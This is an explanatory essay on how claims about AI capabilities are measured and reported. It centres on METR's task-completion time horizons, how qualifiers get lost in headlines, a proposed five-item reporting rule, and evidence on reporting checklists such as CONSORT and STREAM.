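Unlike an incident report, which describes what an AI system did on one occasion, a capability claim describes what a system can do in general. Readers use capability claims to decide whether to trust a system with a task or worry about what it might do. Studies have found that people both overestimate and underestimate AI's abilities, which makes vague claims matter more.

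### Where people guess too high and too low

People seem to overrate AI most when a task is easy or an answer looks plausible. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate how much AI helps with simple tasks. Participants who used AI did not finish significantly faster than those who worked alone (p = 0.10), and they reported slightly more mental effort (2.11 versus 1.99 on a seven-point scale). In a user study reported in *An Approach to Grounding AI Model Evaluations in Human-derived Criteria* (2025), participants often assumed that an AI's wrong answers were right, and sometimes doubted their own judgement when they disagreed with it.

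People tend to underrate a system after watching it make mistakes. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experiments from 2015 in which people avoided a forecasting algorithm after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) also found too little trust in AI. Participants who worked with a less accurate AI were more likely to think it worse than the average human, but the difference was small (d = 0.31), so their opinions only loosely followed its accuracy.

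Specialists can also underestimate how fast AI is improving. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that by the end of the year, the best AI would complete about half of the software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best figure at the time was about five hours. By early March it was about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative.

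So a person could expect too much of a model's current answer while underestimating what next year's model will be able to do. Making every description of AI more modest would correct the first error but make the second worse.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Cotra's forecast used METR's "time horizon", which measures an AI system's ability as a length of time. In METR's original paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined the 50% horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

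METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates an AI agent's 50% horizon. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of self-contained tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has only an expert's estimate of the time. The agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results to estimate its chance of success at each task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which that chance is one half.

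If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, METR would expect it to complete about half of the software tasks, of the kind METR tests, that take a skilled person 16 hours. The 16 hours measure how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The figure also does not mean that the model could replace a programmer for two working days. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, whereas a programmer's ordinary work depends on earlier conversations, other people and knowledge of the company's code. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire or freelancer, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours.

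"Five in ten" also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on each task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks were in the first third could rely on the model for those, but the single figure doesn't identify them.

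### Why the 80% figure is shorter

Models fail more often on longer tasks, so a model that has to succeed 80% of the time can take on only shorter ones. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, as tdo (2025) reported in a forum post. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so those two horizons determine the rest of it. If *t* is the time a person needs in minutes, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/137)^0.815), which gives:

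| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 17% |

If a newer model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours had a curve of the same shape, its 80% horizon would be just under three hours. A newspaper could accurately report either number, but the two would give readers very different impressions.

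Some jobs need much higher reliability than 80%. In METR's (2026) list of common misreadings, one of the original paper's main authors writes that some tasks aren't worth automating below a 98% success rate. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need about 300 varied tasks at each length and almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

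The same list warns that a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can hand every shorter task to the model. For example, a company might give a model ten tasks that would each take an employee 16 hours, or 160 hours in all. If the model completes five, the company doesn't know which five until someone has checked all ten. If each check takes two hours, the staff spend 20 hours on checking and 80 on redoing the failures, and save 60. If each check takes eight hours, checking takes 80 hours and the staff save no time.

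### METR's latest figures

The horizon for the best model rose from about 50 minutes in March 2025 to about 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its task set had too few long tasks.

METR then added much longer and more open-ended tasks and published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. A 40-hour working week is at the top of the range that Cotra had thought likely for the end of the year.

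Individual figures are very uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. So if a headline says one model has "overtaken" another by an hour or two, the difference may be only noise.

The trend is much more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. But equal jumps on the chart may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than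 going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls METR's tasks contrived and says that METR timed too small and unrepresentative a group of people. METR's own researchers agree that real work is messier, and the new results support this view. METR had models design tests of AI for its staff to use, and the staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, one recent model reached "borderline above the bar" on this work, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

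*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. However, Naam estimated those horizons from a different index of AI performance rather than METR's direct measurements, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. People inside these companies may also give AI harder or vaguer tasks than METR does.

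### How the figure loses its qualifiers

Faisal's headline says AI can finish "a Week's Worth of Human Work". The article mentions judgement-heavy tasks that models fail, but not the success rate on the week-long ones. If that rate is METR's usual 50%, about half of those attempts fail. The headline also generalises from week-long software tasks to a week of work in general, which for most people includes meetings, customers and physical tasks. Follow-up work to the original paper found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen.

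More careful writers drop qualifiers too. In its executive summary, the United Nations panel cites a study of "certain software tasks", in which the length of task the best systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. "Certain" and "software" limit the claim, but the summary gives no success rate. The panel then predicts that, if the trend continues, agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. A minister who reads only the summary could reasonably conclude that agents will complete them reliably.

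Dropping a qualifier can also make AI sound worse than it is. On 18 November, OpenAI published figures on its own coding agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents succeeded without human help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026)). The summary line of Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) says that agents "fail 75%" of the complex inference tasks, but that 75% may include tasks that an agent completed after a person stepped in.

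### Five facts a capability claim needs

These cases suggest a content rule that any claim about what a model can do should state the task, the success rate, the comparison group, the help given and the date. The Associated Press already asks reporters to say how well a system performs, but a performance figure is hard to interpret without the other four details.

- The task matters because results vary so much from one kind of work to the next, as OpenAI's 79% and 25% show.
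- The success rate matters because the same model can have a horizon of two hours or 25 minutes.
- The comparison group is the people whose time or accuracy the model has to match. METR's testers have about five years' experience on average, and a top engineer would be faster. METR also ignores the attempts in which they failed. ErnestScribbler found that counting these raises the horizons by 28–47%.
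- Help includes human intervention, internet access and the software tools around a model.
- The date matters because figures go out of date quickly. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours in March 2026, and 46% in October. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a figure that is a year old is too low by a factor of about ten.

The table checks three claims against the list.

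| Claim | Task | Success rate | Comparison group | Help given | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faisal's headline | "Human work" | Missing | Humans in general | Missing | "Now" |
| United Nations: "expert-level reasoning in mathematics and science" | Two whole fields | Missing | "Expert", undefined | Missing | "Recent years" |
| OpenAI's figure, as EconoTimes reports it | Research tasks of two to four hours | 46% | A person, by estimate | No human intervention | October 2026 |

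OpenAI's claim includes all five items in one sentence, although for the comparison group it gives only an estimate of how long a person would take. The range of uncertainty is worth adding as a sixth item when it is as wide as METR's.

"Expert-level" is a poor description because it could mean at least four things. The model might score as well as a typical expert on an exam, match the best experts, do a small part of an expert's job, or produce work that an employer would accept from an expert. A model that matches a typical expert on an exam may still produce work an employer would reject. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

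The phrase can also be too weak. If a model solves problems that no specialist could, "expert-level" hides the most important thing about it. A writer can avoid both errors by replacing the phrase with the result, as in this invented example:

> In October 2026 the model solved 70 of 100 unpublished physics problems without internet access or human help. Twelve physicists with doctorates solved 55 on average, with an hour for each problem.

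Readers can now see that the model beat these physicists at solving set problems within an hour, and that the result doesn't cover choosing which problems are worth solving. Warnings can be written the same way. "Expert-level virology knowledge" may frighten some readers and bore others, but health officials could act on the number of laboratory faults that a model and a group of virologists each diagnosed correctly.

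However, a strict version of the rule could suppress warnings. When METR's tasks became too easy for the best models, a rule requiring a precise figure would have kept journalists from reporting on the strongest systems. Writers should be able to say "at least 16 hours" or "nobody has measured this" when no precise figure exists.

### Whether checklists get facts reported

Medicine has the longest experience with rules like this. CONSORT, first published in 1996, is a checklist of what a report of a randomised trial should include, such as how the researchers assigned patients to groups and decided how many to include. It covers much the same information as the five facts, including what the researchers tested, on whom and against what.

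Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) reviewed 50 evaluations of the CONSORT checklist, covering 16,604 trials. Papers in journals that endorsed the checklist did better than papers in other journals on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. The reviewers considered many of the evaluations weak. The evaluations were also not experiments, and journals that endorse CONSORT may attract more careful researchers or employ more editors.

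Later experiments suggest that handing out a checklist does little. Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016) tested an online tool that gave authors a version of CONSORT tailored to their trial when they revised their papers. Papers in the tool group reported 51% of the most important items, against 47% in the control group, a difference that chance could explain. More than a third of the manuscripts that journals had entered were excluded from the analysis, mostly because they weren't reports of randomised trials.

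Reporting improved more when someone checked the manuscripts. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 24 manuscripts at the journal BMJ Open to normal peer review, with or without an added check by someone who knew CONSORT well. The checker looked for eight core items in each manuscript and asked the authors for any that were missing. The checked papers adequately reported about 1.4 more of the eight items. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the experience with ARRIVE, where a checklist without compliance checks changed almost nothing.

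AI researchers have started to write similar standards. In 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for the reports that developers release with new models, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and other organisations. Its first version covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A developer following it would explain what a test measures and how it relates to the threat, how they got the best performance out of the model, how people or other baselines performed, and how the results affected the company's decisions. This would provide most of the five facts and enough detail for outsiders to judge the test. STREAM comes with a three-page template, so following it takes little work compared with running the tests.

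STREAM is voluntary, and developers' record on voluntary disclosure is poor. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project that scores AI companies on what they make public, companies averaged 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The project revised its questions between editions, so the fall doesn't reflect changes in conduct alone, and the index covers much besides testing, including training data and energy use. But the spread suggests that near-full disclosure is possible and that most companies choose not to provide it.

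Companies may disclose a figure without the evidence for it. METR examined internal data at Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that AI might be doubling the speed of the company's progress. Naam writes that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence. A company may have good reasons to keep some details from competitors or attackers, but readers then have to take the estimate on trust. Naam credits OpenAI, whose figures included the unflattering 25%, with setting the standard for openness on this subject, and says that Google has begun to follow.

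A developer that fills in its own template can leave out unflattering information, and readers who don't know what the template contains won't notice. The fix that worked at BMJ Open would be easy to copy. Before release, an outside evaluator could compare each model report with the checklist and list every item the developer had left blank or marked as secret. Journalists could then print "the company did not say how often the model succeeds" on launch day, when most of the coverage appears.
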